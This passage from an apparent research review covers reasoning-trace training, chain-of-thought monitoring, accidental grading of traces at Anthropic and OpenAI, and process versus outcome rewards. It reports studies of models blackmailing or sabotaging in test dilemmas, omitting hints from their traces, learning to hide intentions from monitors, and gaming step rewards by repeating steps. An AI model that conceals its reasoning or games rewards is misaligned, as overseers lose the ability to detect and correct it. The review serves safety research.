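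Motif 3's developers also switched off answer checking at this stage. They had trained six of the seven specialists with checkable rewards, but the student learned only from the specialists' probabilities. If a specialist had learned to reach right answers through bad reasoning, the student would learn that reasoning too, and nothing in the merging stage would correct it.

### Teaching a model what to reason about

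A second group of researchers wants traces to contain particular considerations. In *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), Guan, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to reason about a written safety policy before answering. They put the relevant policy in the prompt and had a model write a trace that applied it to the request. Another model, which could also see the policy, filtered out poor examples. The researchers then removed the policy from the prompt and fine-tuned on the request, trace and answer, so the trained model had to apply the rules from memory.

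The researchers argue that a model trained on labels for good and bad answers has to infer the rules from examples, and that a model that has learned the rules directly should handle unfamiliar requests better. Their trained models resisted more attempts to trick them into giving harmful answers and also refused fewer harmless requests. The researchers used examples to shape the reasoning traces. They also used RL, but hid the traces from the grader at that stage so that it wouldn't reward them, because they didn't want to encourage deceptive reasoning.

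*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared teaching good behaviour with teaching the reasons for it. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in an average of 22% of cases when tested in fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Fine-tuning it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant passing up the chance to misbehave in similar situations reduced the rate only to 15%.

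For a second dataset, they generated responses with added instructions in the prompt, such as to be open about uncertainty and leave final decisions to humans, then removed the instructions before training. The assistant still behaved well in every example, but it more often explained its ethical reasons. Training on these responses reduced misbehaviour to about 3%. Results were similar when each dataset contained exactly 8,000 examples, so dataset size doesn't explain the difference.

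The researchers got the same improvement from only 3 million tokens of conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and asked the AI for advice, compared with about 85 million tokens in the largest set of dilemmas that the AI faced itself. The quality of the responses mattered most. When Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's written account of how it should behave, the misbehaviour rate was about 1%. Without that step, it was 19%. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader audit, which is stronger evidence of a general change than success on dilemmas like those in the training data.

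Kutasov and colleagues turned extended thinking off in these experiments, and the reasons appeared in the answers that users see, so the results don't directly show what happens when developers shape private reasoning traces. They also don't fully isolate the effect of reasons, because the added instructions and the rewriting could have improved the responses in other ways. The results suggest that models learn more from a demonstration when it includes a good explanation.

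Training a model on admirable reasoning may teach it that its reasoning should look admirable, whatever produced its decision. A commenter on one of Redwood Research's posts about OpenAI raised this concern about fine-tuning on traces in general, and suggested that without this training a model might have reasoned openly about its misaligned goals. The commenter was unsure how much this matters in practice.

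### The case for leaving traces ungraded

The third view starts from the use of traces in oversight. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations argued that models reasoning in human language offer a rare opportunity, because another model can read the trace and look for an intention to misbehave. They acknowledged that this would miss some misbehaviour, as every known method of oversight does.

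OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) explains why traces might be informative. A model's answers have to be polite, helpful and harmless, but if nobody grades the trace, training doesn't push the model to make it look good. RL also reinforces reasoning that helps the model reach high-scoring answers, so the trace should contain reasoning that the model actually uses.

This argument fails if graders start to reward the trace for how it looks. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) found that rewarding good-looking reasoning can teach a model to hide its intentions while it continues to misbehave.

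RL changes how a model reasons even if the reward depends only on the answer, because GRPO's updates cover the trace too. Leaving the trace ungraded rules out rewards that depend on its content, such as the bonus DeepSeek gave R1 for reasoning in the right language. It also rules out using PRMs as rewards when the steps they score are part of the trace. A developer who wants both step-level feedback and an ungraded trace would have to apply the feedback to a separate written solution.

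### How much do traces reveal?

Researchers usually test faithfulness as Sivakumaran and colleagues did, by checking whether a trace mentions a hint that changed the answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) used six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Unfaithful traces were longer on average than faithful ones, so length is a poor guide to whether a trace is faithful. Outcome-based RL made traces somewhat more faithful at first, but the improvement levelled off.

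*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) ran the same kind of test on 12 open-weight models. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and with each of six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, the share of traces that acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted this share better than its size did.

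How often models acknowledged a hint also depended on the kind of hint. They acknowledged only 53.9% of hints that appealed to a user's opinion, which matters because flattery is a known risk of training on human preferences. Young also cites an experiment on logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A single percentage is therefore a poor guide to how open a model will be in another situation.

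The measurements also depend on how researchers define an acknowledgement. Young classified the same 10,276 cases with three methods and got overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. Young takes this to mean that models recognise a hint's influence and then leave it out of the answer. A less troubling explanation is that answers are short and leave out most of what is in the trace. Either way, someone who reads only the answer will usually miss the hint's influence.

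Hint tests may make traces look less useful than they are. A model can follow a hint without writing anything down, whereas a long and complicated plan usually requires written steps. Anthropic relies on this distinction in its 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview. The company has little confidence that any leading model gives a complete account of its reasoning, but it does claim that if a subject doesn't appear legibly in the trace, the model probably isn't doing sophisticated step-by-step reasoning about it. As evidence, Anthropic found that replacing the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase didn't hurt performance, so the model was probably not relying on a hidden code in the exact wording.

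OpenAI's evaluations, which cover 13 kinds of test in 24 environments, likewise test whether traces help a monitor, without requiring the traces to be complete. In almost every setting, a monitor that read the trace did substantially better than one that saw only the model's actions and answers. Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. One exception was a test of reasoning about sycophancy, on which monitors did very poorly.

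OpenAI also tracked two of its large RL runs and found no meaningful decline in monitorability, with some improvement early on. Two runs are a small sample, and the researchers warn that much more RL could have a different effect. They also found that using a smaller model that reasons for longer makes monitoring easier, with some tradeoffs. The smaller model can nearly match a larger one that reasons briefly, and more of its thinking appears in the trace.

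A trace is also more trustworthy if the model can't easily change what it contains. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that leading models had little control over what their traces contained. This eases concerns about deliberate concealment, but a model can still leave out an influence without deliberately hiding it.

### When graders saw the traces by accident

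Developers have not always kept traces away from graders. Anthropic disclosed in April 2026 that a technical error had given its reward code access to traces in about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's RL episodes. These episodes involved using a computer's graphical interface, office tasks, and a small set of science and engineering problems. The code sometimes included preference models, so learned judgements of quality could have affected how the model reasoned. Anthropic doesn't know whether the error significantly changed Mythos Preview's reasoning, but considers it plausible that it affected the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

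Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes two earlier incidents. A separate error had exposed fewer than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's samples, mostly near the end of training. Traces from Claude Opus 4 had also reached graders, apparently because Anthropic hadn't decided whether to prevent this.

Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, estimates that someone could have noticed the larger error in a few hours by reading 100 random inputs to the reward code. If 8% of episodes are affected, the chance that 100 random ones include none is about 0.02% (0.92¹⁰⁰). The smaller error would have been much harder to catch, because at a rate of 0.01%, a sample of 100 would include no affected episodes 99% of the time. An automated test could do better by changing the trace, leaving the rest of the response alone and checking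 whether the reward changes.

In its post, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its own traces away from graders. In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had made a similar mistake. It had built a system to detect such exposure, used it to scan earlier training runs, and found that some graders had seen traces. The affected models included GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of trajectories (complete records of the model's attempts at a task).

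OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability. Seeing the traces had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and the models' monitorability stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found that its monitorability score was unaffected. In other experiments, it deliberately graded traces to see how much pressure it took to change them. All but one of these experiments involved more affected samples than the training of any released model.

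OpenAI had shared a draft of its analysis with outside reviewers. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with the analysis. The reviewer judged that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the accidental grading would otherwise have raised about deploying the models.

The training may still have suppressed rare but important content. Suppose a model mentions a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, which make up 1.5% of the total, and the grader gives those mentioning it a lower score. That would be 15 trajectories in every million. The model could learn to stop mentioning the wish without changing anything else about its traces, and its monitorability score would stay the same. OpenAI told the reviewer that this was unlikely but could not share its reasons. The reviewer put the chance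 that the training had suppressed such evidence at around 3%.

Comparing graders can't rule this out either. Two graders that can't see the trace will sometimes disagree because their prompts differ slightly. If that happens 3% of the time, the comparison wouldn't reveal a 1% effect from seeing the trace. Yet a 1% effect might matter in a very large training run. If the run contained ten trillion tokens, as Redwood Research guesses, up to 1.5 billion of them could have been affected. Nobody has published good evidence on how much weak pressure it takes to remove a rare kind of statement from a model's traces.

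Even in this scenario, a monitor might detect the model planning a harmful action, because the model would need to reason about how to carry it out. The greater loss would be early evidence that the model had dangerous goals.

### Pressures that remain

Even if graders never see the traces, training on answers can change them, because a model may not distinguish sharply between the two kinds of text. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guesses that this has affected Claude's traces more than the accidental grading did, although he hasn't tested the idea. Training a new model on an older one's traces may also make the new model's traces less informative. If the older model learned to leave things out of its reasoning, the new one may learn to do the same.

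Recent evidence supports part of this concern. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that RL and model-generated data can both give models more control over what their traces contain. Better pretraining and some changes in model design also let models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. The researchers call these two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expect models to become harder to monitor as they become more capable. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several of the properties that make systems monitorable were already weakening in its tests of unreleased models.

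If traces are deteriorating anyway, leaving them alone may not be enough. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra training stage that rewards traces for being informative about the model's output. They measure this by mutual information, the amount by which reading the trace reduces uncertainty about the output. If a model is equally likely to comply with a request or refuse it, the trace provides one bit of information if it shows which the model will do, and zero if it gives no clue.

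The reward requires no human labels or monitor, so it doesn't directly teach the model to satisfy a particular grader. Bakker and Anwar tested it on three models whose traces earlier training had made less informative, and monitorability improved in all three. The reward also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models whose traces had not been degraded. However, a trace can predict an output well without revealing why the model chose it. A model that always states its answer in the trace and then repeats it would score well on this measure, even if a hint had determined the answer.

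## Does feedback on each step beat feedback on the answer?

Several studies have directly compared step feedback with answer feedback, and the results depend on what the researchers measured and how they used the feedback. For example, step labels can help a reward model choose among finished solutions without making that model a good target for RL.

### Grade-school problems: similar answers, different reasoning

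Uesato and colleagues ran the first broad comparison at DeepMind in 2022, with a model of 70 billion parameters and about 7,100 training problems from GSM8K. They trained their most process-based policy with SFT on the human-written solutions. For the most outcome-based policy, they used only five worked solutions, as examples in the prompt. The model generated 96 solutions to each training problem, and the researchers fine-tuned it on those that reached the right answer, repeating the process for up to five rounds, much as in STaR.

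They also trained an ORM and a PRM. The PRM started from the ORM and learned from human labels on about 9,900 steps in 1,560 solutions. For each test problem, each policy wrote 96 solutions, and the researchers chose one by majority vote or with a reward model.

Human raters then checked the reasoning in 200 correctly answered problems per system. In the ranges below, the lower figure counts a mistake only if both raters marked it, and the upper figure counts it if either did:

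| Training of the policy | Chosen by | Final-answer error | Trace error (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL on answers, no SFT | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% (7.9–31.7) |
| SFT on human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0) |
| RL on answers, no SFT | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% (2.1–22.8) |
| SFT | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% (0.6–8.3) |
| SFT | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% (0.5–6.5) |
| SFT, then RL on answers | ORM | 14.2% | 3.7% (0.5–6.9) |
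| RL against the ORM, no SFT | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% (2.6–8.4) |
| SFT, then RL against the ORM | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% (0.0–6.8) |
| SFT, then RL against the PRM | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% (0.5–7.1) |

The policy trained on answers and the policy trained on human solutions had similar final-answer error rates. With a majority vote, the policy trained on answers got about 16 more of the 1,319 test problems wrong. But it needed much less supervision, because an answer takes one to four tokens and a worked solution takes hundreds.

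The systems differed more in their reasoning. Uesato and colleagues report a trace error of 12.4% at best for RL directly on answers, compared with 3.8% for their best process-based system. However, the 12.4% applies only to the policy that had no SFT on human solutions. With SFT before RL on answers, the trace error was 3.7%. Answer rewards therefore did little or no harm to a policy that had already learned from good solutions, but they didn't teach sound reasoning as well as those solutions did.

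The ranges are wide because the raters often disagreed. If a mistake counts only when both raters marked it, the trace error rates fall from 12.4% and 4.4% to 2.1% and 0.6%, or about four problems and one problem. Both counts give the same order, which supports the general trend but not a precise ratio. Some of the mistakes were mild. In one example, the model correctly works out that Tyrion uses six face masks a day, then writes that he "goes out 6 face masks every day" and still reaches the right total.

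The human step labels added little. Choosing solutions with the process reward model instead of the outcome reward model lowered the supervised fine-tuned policy's trace error from 4.4% to 3.5%, a difference of about two problems in 200. Most of the improvement came from the human-written solutions and from using a reward model of either kind.

This happened partly because the ORM had learned to judge steps. Its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the answer-based labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a bad step was easier for the ORM than working out the final answer. RL against the ORM could therefore improve reasoning without step labels. For the policy without SFT, it reduced trace error from 12.4% to 5.5%.

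They warn that this may hold only in mathematics, where a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. An assistant rewarded for user satisfaction might score well by manipulating people, and those scores would not train a reward model to mark the manipulation as a bad step.

More recent evidence fits this warning. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained graders with RL on their final verdict alone, and the graders became better at locating the first wrong step. Their accuracy rose by 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points on records of agents' actions, a smaller gain than on mathematics. An agent can fail by omitting a necessary action, so its record may contain no clearly wrong step.

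### Harder problems and 800,000 labels

Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with a stronger model, harder problems and many more labels. The 800,000 step labels in PRM800K cover about 75,000 solutions to 12,000 MATH problems. The researchers collected labels in ten rounds and retrained the PRM between rounds. Labelers mostly saw solutions that the current PRM rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, so each one was likely to contain a mistake the PRM had missed.

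PRM800K's step labels depended partly on known answers. A program checked answers to select the solutions for labeling, and labelers could see the correct answer, though not a worked solution. PRM800K is therefore weak evidence about how well people could label steps on problems whose answers nobody knows.

The final process reward model (PRM), fine-tuned from GPT-4, picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the 500 test problems, while an outcome reward model (ORM) fine-tuned from the same model did only slightly better than a majority vote. The PRM's lead grew as the number of solutions to choose from increased, so it was better at picking out rare correct solutions from among wrong ones.

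But the two large reward models learned from different solutions. The ORM's training set was about ten times larger and contained 100 random solutions to each problem, while the PRM's contained mostly wrong solutions chosen because they were convincing. Adding PRM800K's solutions to the ORM's data didn't help. Even so, we can't tell from the 78.2% result how much of the PRM's lead came from step labels and how much from the choice of solutions.

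For a fairer test, Lightman and colleagues trained much smaller reward models, using the large PRM in place of human labelers. The reward models in each comparison learned from the same solutions. One kind received the large PRM's label for each step, another received only its label for the whole solution, and a third received a check of the final answer. The researchers then used each model to choose among 500 solutions per problem.

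Step labels gave the best results with every amount of data, from 1 to 200 solutions per problem. The large PRM's verdicts on whole solutions also worked noticeably better than answer checks, because the PRM could reject a solution that reached the right answer by faulty reasoning. So part of the advantage of step labels over answer checks comes from more accurate marking, and the rest comes from showing where the mistake is. This comparison is the study's strongest evidence that step labels help a reward model, although a model supplied the labels and people may be less consistent.

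Choosing which solutions to label also helped. In a variant of the small-scale experiment, a reward model trained on one solution per problem scored 1,000 more for each, and the researchers labeled mainly convincing wrong ones. They estimate that this method, a form of active learning, made each label as useful as about 2.6 labels on randomly chosen solutions. The estimate compares the slopes of fitted trend lines, and performance with the largest dataset fell slightly below its trend. Retraining the selection model along the way made the process unstable and did not improve results.

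The PRM kept its advantage on exams released after the model's pretraining data was collected. Choosing from 100 solutions to each of 234 questions, it picked the right answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the ORM and 61.3% for a majority vote. Its lead over the ORM was about 21 questions overall, ranging from 18 points on Advanced Placement calculus to only 4 points, or three to four questions, on the American Mathematics Competitions.

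These experiments tested selection among finished solutions. Lightman and colleagues deliberately did not use RL to train the model that wrote the solutions, so their results don't show whether training against the PRM would improve that model. RL can train a model to write text that the PRM overrates, as happened when DeepSeek tried unsuccessfully to use a PRM for R1.

Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference from the earlier study mainly to the amount of data. In their small-scale experiment, a little step supervision performed about as well as a lot of answer supervision, which is roughly the comparison Uesato and colleagues had made. With more labels, step supervision did better. Their explanation is plausible, since PRM800K contains about 80 times as many labels as the earlier study used, but the problems were also harder, which should itself favour step labels.

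### How much do missing step labels cost in theory?

Lightman and colleagues attribute the PRM's success to easier credit assignment. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, under certain conditions, the amount of data needed without step labels does not grow exponentially with the length of a solution.

They start with a fixed set of recorded attempts, each with only its total reward R. They then look for a step-level reward function, r̂, whose values add up to the right totals, by minimizing

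Σ [r̂(step 1) + r̂(step 2) + … + r̂(step H) − R]²

where H is the number of steps and the outer sum covers all the attempts. In the same way, a person with enough restaurant bills could work out the price of each dish from the totals, provided the dishes appeared in different combinations. An ordinary RL algorithm can then train on the estimated step rewards.

Estimating a new policy's average reward with r̂ gives an error of at most roughly

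H × √(H × C × log(N/δ) / n)

where n is the number of attempts, N the number of reward functions considered, and δ the small probability that the bound fails. C measures how well the data cover the new policy's behaviour. It is the largest ratio between how often the new policy takes some action in some situation and how often the data contain it.

Suppose a task has ten steps with two options at each, and earlier choices don't affect later situations. If the new policy always takes the first option and the recorded attempts took it half the time, C is 2. But only one in 1,024 recorded attempts follows the new policy's whole path, and the 1,024 doubles with each extra step. Analyses that compare whole paths depend on that larger number, while this one depends on C.

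The proof has to deal with errors that cancel, because the estimate can overrate an early step and underrate a later one, yet still get the total right. When many different beginnings lead to the same situation, the rest of the attempt doesn't depend on which beginning it was, so the later steps can't cancel all the errors that differ between beginnings. The remaining errors show up in the totals.

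Outcome feedback can still require many more attempts than step-level feedback, because Jia, Rakhlin and Xie show only that the number of extra attempts is polynomial in the number of steps. By this bound, going from 10 steps to 50 with the same error and coverage could require 125 times as many attempts.

The conditions also fit language models poorly, because the situation is normally all the text so far, and two different beginnings never lead to the same situation. In the ten-step example, C would rise from 2 to 1,024. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie point this out when they discuss DPO. They also assume that the true step rewards are among the functions considered. They leave to future work the case where a policy collects new attempts as it learns, as in GRPO.

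The theorem is also about achieving a high total reward. If that total comes from checking the answer, the flawed shirt solution gets the full reward, and the theorem doesn't guarantee better reasoning. The result is a good reason to doubt that step labels are always necessary for high scores, but it doesn't show how much they help in practice.

A second theorem shows that, when step rewards are estimated from fresh attempts, rewarding each step by how much it changes the chance of success, as Setlur and colleagues proposed, leaves the best policy unchanged. But rewarding the chance of success itself, as plain Monte Carlo labels do, can make a worse policy look best. In one constructed case, the resulting policy's average reward is at least a third of a point below the best policy's, on a scale from 0 to 1.

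A step can be rewarded for how much it changes the chance of success or for the level that chance reaches. If one step raises the chance from 50% to 80% and another raises it to 100%, rewarding changes gives a total of 0.5, while rewarding levels gives 1.8. Repeating a useless step between them adds nothing to the first total but adds 0.8 to the second, so rewarding levels can train the policy to take useless steps. *ViStep-RL* (2026) compared the two kinds of reward in a visual agent with 3 billion parameters. The strict success rate was 25.8% with rewards for changes in progress and 22.6% with rewards for the level of progress at every step.

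### Training a policy on step rewards

Lightman and colleagues did not test what happens when the policy itself trains on step feedback. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) did so in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, using GRPO to train Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with about half a billion parameters, on GSM8K. They rewarded the answer, the steps or a mixture of both. The step reward was the share of the model's steps that matched a calculation in the reference solution, with a penalty for solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the reference.

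Step rewards alone led to 63.7% accuracy, compared with 53.8% for answer rewards alone. A mixture of the two reached 61.1% with 90% of the weight on steps, but with 10% on steps it reached 49.3%, worse than using no step reward. Each figure comes from a single training run, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

The step reward also contained more information than whether each step was sound. It gave the policy feedback on every intermediate result in a human-written solution, and it could penalize a correct method that solution didn't use. The experiment shows that this extra information can help a very small model, but it doesn't show that step feedback is better when the step and answer rewards draw on the same information.

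The traces were another matter. According to the paper's abstract, step rewards produced more valid reasoning and solution lengths closer to the reference. The paper's own results on 45 sample questions show the opposite:

| Reward | Accuracy, full test | Valid traces, 45 questions | Deviation from reference length, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 33.1% | 56% | 3.0 |
| Steps only | 63.7% | 22% | 6.5 |
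| Answer only | 53.8% | 40% | 3.6 |
| 90% steps, 10% answer | 61.1% | 60% | 3.5 |

The model trained only on steps often repeated steps or strayed from the right calculation before returning to it. The reward may have encouraged this. If three of four steps match the reference, the score is 0.75. If the program also credits repeats, writing two of the matching steps again raises the score to 5/6, or 0.83, without improving the argument. The size of the gap is uncertain, since 22% of 45 questions is only ten. Still, Palandye and colleagues' results don't support the idea that rewarding steps automatically produces better reasoning.

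For larger tasks, other researchers have found step rewards more useful as a supplement to answer rewards. *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (2026) trained agents that gather evidence before answering. The agents scored 47.3 when rewarded only for the evidence, 57.7 when rewarded only for the answer, and 61.4 when rewarded for both. Rewarding only the answer therefore beat rewarding only the steps, the reverse of the small model's result. An agent can find the right evidence and still draw the wrong conclusion from it, so rewarding evidence alone leaves part of the task untrained.

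### Which action deserves the credit?

An agent may take 50 actions before it learns whether it succeeded, and GRPO gives every action the same advantage. Researchers often study this problem in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated shopping site.

*Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) introduces ProVer, which looks for the actions that determined whether an attempt succeeded. A language model acting as a judge compares a successful attempt with failed ones and proposes a short segment that may have been decisive. To check this, ProVer restores the simulation to the moments just before and just after the segment and has the policy continue several times from each.

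Suppose 4 of 16 attempts succeed. ProVer's version of GRPO subtracts the average reward without dividing by the standard deviation, so each successful attempt has an advantage of 0.75. If 2 of 8 continuations succeed when started before the segment and 6 of 8 succeed when started after it, the estimated gain is 0.5. With the bonus at full weight, actions in the segment get an advantage of 1.25, while the rest of the attempt stays at 0.75. If the estimated gain is zero or negative, ProVer leaves the segment's advantage unchanged.

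Averaged over ALFWorld, WebShop and a question-answering task with search, ProVer's relative improvement over GRPO was 9.9% for a model with 2 billion parameters and 7.1% for one with 4 billion. ProVer also had a better average than a version of GRPO given as many attempts as ProVer, so the extra attempts don't explain the whole improvement.

But the estimates are noisy. If the policy continues eight times from each point and succeeds half the time from both, a worthless segment will appear to help about 40% of the time. ProVer ignores the cases where a segment appears to hurt, so some useless actions will receive a bonus. The method also needs at least one success in the group and an environment that it can rewind, which is easy in a simulator but difficult after the agent has sent an email.

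Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models*, instead ask a general-purpose model whether each action made progress. Their method, DM-PRM, uses a commercial model that answers yes-or-no questions with probabilities, and needs no step labels or additional training. It turns each probability p into a credit:

credit = (p − mean) / max(std, 0.1)

The mean and standard deviation cover all the actions in a group of attempts at the same task, and the 0.1 stops tiny differences from becoming large credits. If the mean is 0.4, the standard deviation is 0.2 and an action scores 0.8, its credit is +2. DM-PRM multiplies this credit by a weight and adds it to the ordinary advantage. The credit can provide a signal even when every attempt fails and GRPO's comparison of outcomes provides none.

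With Qwen2.5-1.5B as the policy, DM-PRM raised GRPO's success rate on ALFWorld from 66.3% to 90.0% in rooms seen during training and from 63.7% to 92.9% in new rooms. On WebShop, the rate rose from 59.1% to 72.2%. Agents trained with DM-PRM also went somewhere new more often, while those trained by GRPO alone tended to return to places they had already visited.

Much of this gain was possible without judging individual steps, though. GiGPO, an earlier method, compares different actions taken from the same state and assigns credit according to how those attempts ended. In Fan and colleagues' own tests, it reached 86.3% in familiar rooms, 86.6% in new ones and 66.1% on WebShop. Adding DM-PRM to GiGPO raised these scores by 4.9, 6.9 and 3.5 points. A large part of GRPO's weakness on these tasks is therefore due to how it assigns credit, which fits Jia, Rakhlin and Xie's suggestion that the gap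 between the two kinds of supervision comes mainly from algorithms.

The source of the step scores made a large difference. When Fan and colleagues replaced the decision model with a simple rule that rewarded any valid action with a new effect, the agent learned to look around and check its inventory, which satisfied the rule without advancing the task. After 60 training iterations, it succeeded in 11.4% of familiar rooms, compared with 37.1% for plain GRPO and 72.1% for DM-PRM. Each figure comes from one run.

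Even good scores for each step could train an agent to behave badly. Early in training on WebShop, the agent usually bought the wrong product, so purchases scored below average and searches scored above it. Adding credits based on the overall average trained the agent to browse more and buy less. Comparing purchases only with other purchases, and searches only with other searches, fixed this.

Two simulated benchmarks and one small policy are not enough to justify the claim in the paper's title. The scoring model is also closed and its training data are unknown, so other researchers can't easily tell why it judges these tasks well.

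### When step feedback pays

A weak policy has the most to gain from feedback on each step, because it has few successes to learn from. Before training, Qwen2.5-1.5B succeeded in 7.6% of familiar ALFWorld rooms. At that rate, if every task were equally hard, all eight attempts in a group would fail 53% of the time. In the first training iteration, all eight failed in 9 of 16 groups on ALFWorld and 14 of 16 on WebShop. Step feedback lets the policy learn from these failures, and the benefit should shrink as successes become more common.

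Long tasks require more computing for each result the model learns from. *T1* (2026), which describes an agent for computer terminals, reports that one batch of attempts takes hundreds of hours of computing in isolated environments, while a pass-or-fail result provides only one bit of information per attempt. Its developers instead reward the number of individual tests that the finished work passes. This is still feedback on the result, so developers can sometimes get a more informative signal without judging the steps.

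Step feedback is also more useful when a mistake could do serious harm. Uesato and colleagues let their system decline to answer the 30% of questions on which the reward model was least confident. The SFT policy's error rate with a PRM fell from 14.1% to 2.7% on the questions it still answered, roughly a fivefold reduction, compared with a threefold reduction for the policy trained only on answers. The SFT policy did about as well with an ORM, so the advantage came mainly from learning good solutions. A tutor or medical adviser that declines when it is likely to be wrong may be worth the cost of those solutions, even if its accuracy on all questions barely changes.

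These benefits depend on labels that reflect real progress. Medical reviewers, for example, follow written rules to judge whether a study is at risk of bias, and a program can check each decision against those rules. *Beyond Outcome Verification* used such checks as step rewards and reported an F1 score 6.5% higher than with rewards for only the result. In *From Verdict to Process* (2026), an agent checks a claim by writing questions, searching for evidence and giving a verdict. Removing the rewards for the first two stages made every model tested perform worse, especially in the quality of its evidence.

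Rewards for individual tool calls are riskier. According to *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026), they can miss broader progress and harm training, as the simple rule did in ALFWorld. If a strong model already solves a fair share of short problems and a program can check the answers, these studies give little reason to collect step labels unless people will also rely on the reasoning.

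## Does a right answer mean the reasoning was right?

A student who learns from a model's solution, or a mathematician who builds on its proof, needs the argument to be right as well as the answer. Uesato and colleagues found reasoning mistakes in some solutions with correct answers, even on grade-school problems. Researchers disagree about whether training on answers alone makes such mistakes more or less common.

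### What an answer reward favours

DeepSeek raised this worry ten months after it had made the case for answer rewards with R1. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue that a model can earn an answer reward through lucky errors, as in the shirt example, and that such a reward is no use for a problem that asks only for a proof. They report that models trained this way often write invalid proofs and approve proofs with obvious flaws.

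The reply is that sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than unsound reasoning, so rewarding answers favours sound reasoning too. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, turn this into a theorem about GRPO. Let p be the share of responses with correct reasoning. Let α be the chance that correct reasoning ends in the right answer, and β the chance that flawed reasoning does. In a large group of responses, the average advantages are

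correct reasoning: (1 − p)(α − β) / σ

flawed reasoning: −p(α − β) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. As long as α is greater than β, training makes correct reasoning more likely. Suppose 30% of responses reason correctly, and that correct reasoning gives the right answer 90% of the time and flawed reasoning 20% of the time. The average advantage is then about +1.00 for correct reasoning and −0.43 for flawed reasoning.

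But these are averages over all flawed reasoning. In the same example, a flawed response that ends in the right answer gets an advantage of +1.20, the same as a sound one, and such responses make up about a third of right answers. Training also reinforces any shortcut that is right more often than the group average, which is 41% here. If guessing a general rule from a few small cases works 60% of the time, its average advantage is +0.39, even though those cases don't prove the rule. Once the policy's overall accuracy passes 60%, training starts to discourage the shortcut. The bad habits most likely to survive are therefore those that reach right answers about as often as sound reasoning does. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption can fail and that training may then reinforce incorrect reasoning.

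### Experts grade whole proofs

In March 2025, leading models did about as well as top human competitors in contests that mark only a numerical answer. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested models on the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) within hours of their release. These problems require full proofs. Each model tried every problem four times. The four graders had all competed for their countries' olympiad teams or reached the final stage of selection, and two of them independently marked each solution out of 7.

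The best of the 11 models, an updated DeepSeek-R1 added in May, averaged 12.6 points out of 42. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 10.3, o3 9.1 and o4-mini 8.0. The other seven, including the original R1, scored 2.0 or less, and only one of their 168 solutions earned full marks. Flawed logic was the most common type of error. Models also treated crucial steps as trivial, and their solutions almost always presented the problem as solved.

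Models may score low on hard proofs because they can't solve the problems, so low scores alone don't show that answer rewards taught bad reasoning. Two of the graders' observations are more direct evidence. Models often noticed a pattern in small cases and asserted that it held in general, which can earn full reward when only the answer counts. They also put final answers in boxes, as their training required, even when the problem didn't call for one. On one problem, the model QwQ correctly found that all even numbers satisfied the conditions but gave only 2 as its final answer.

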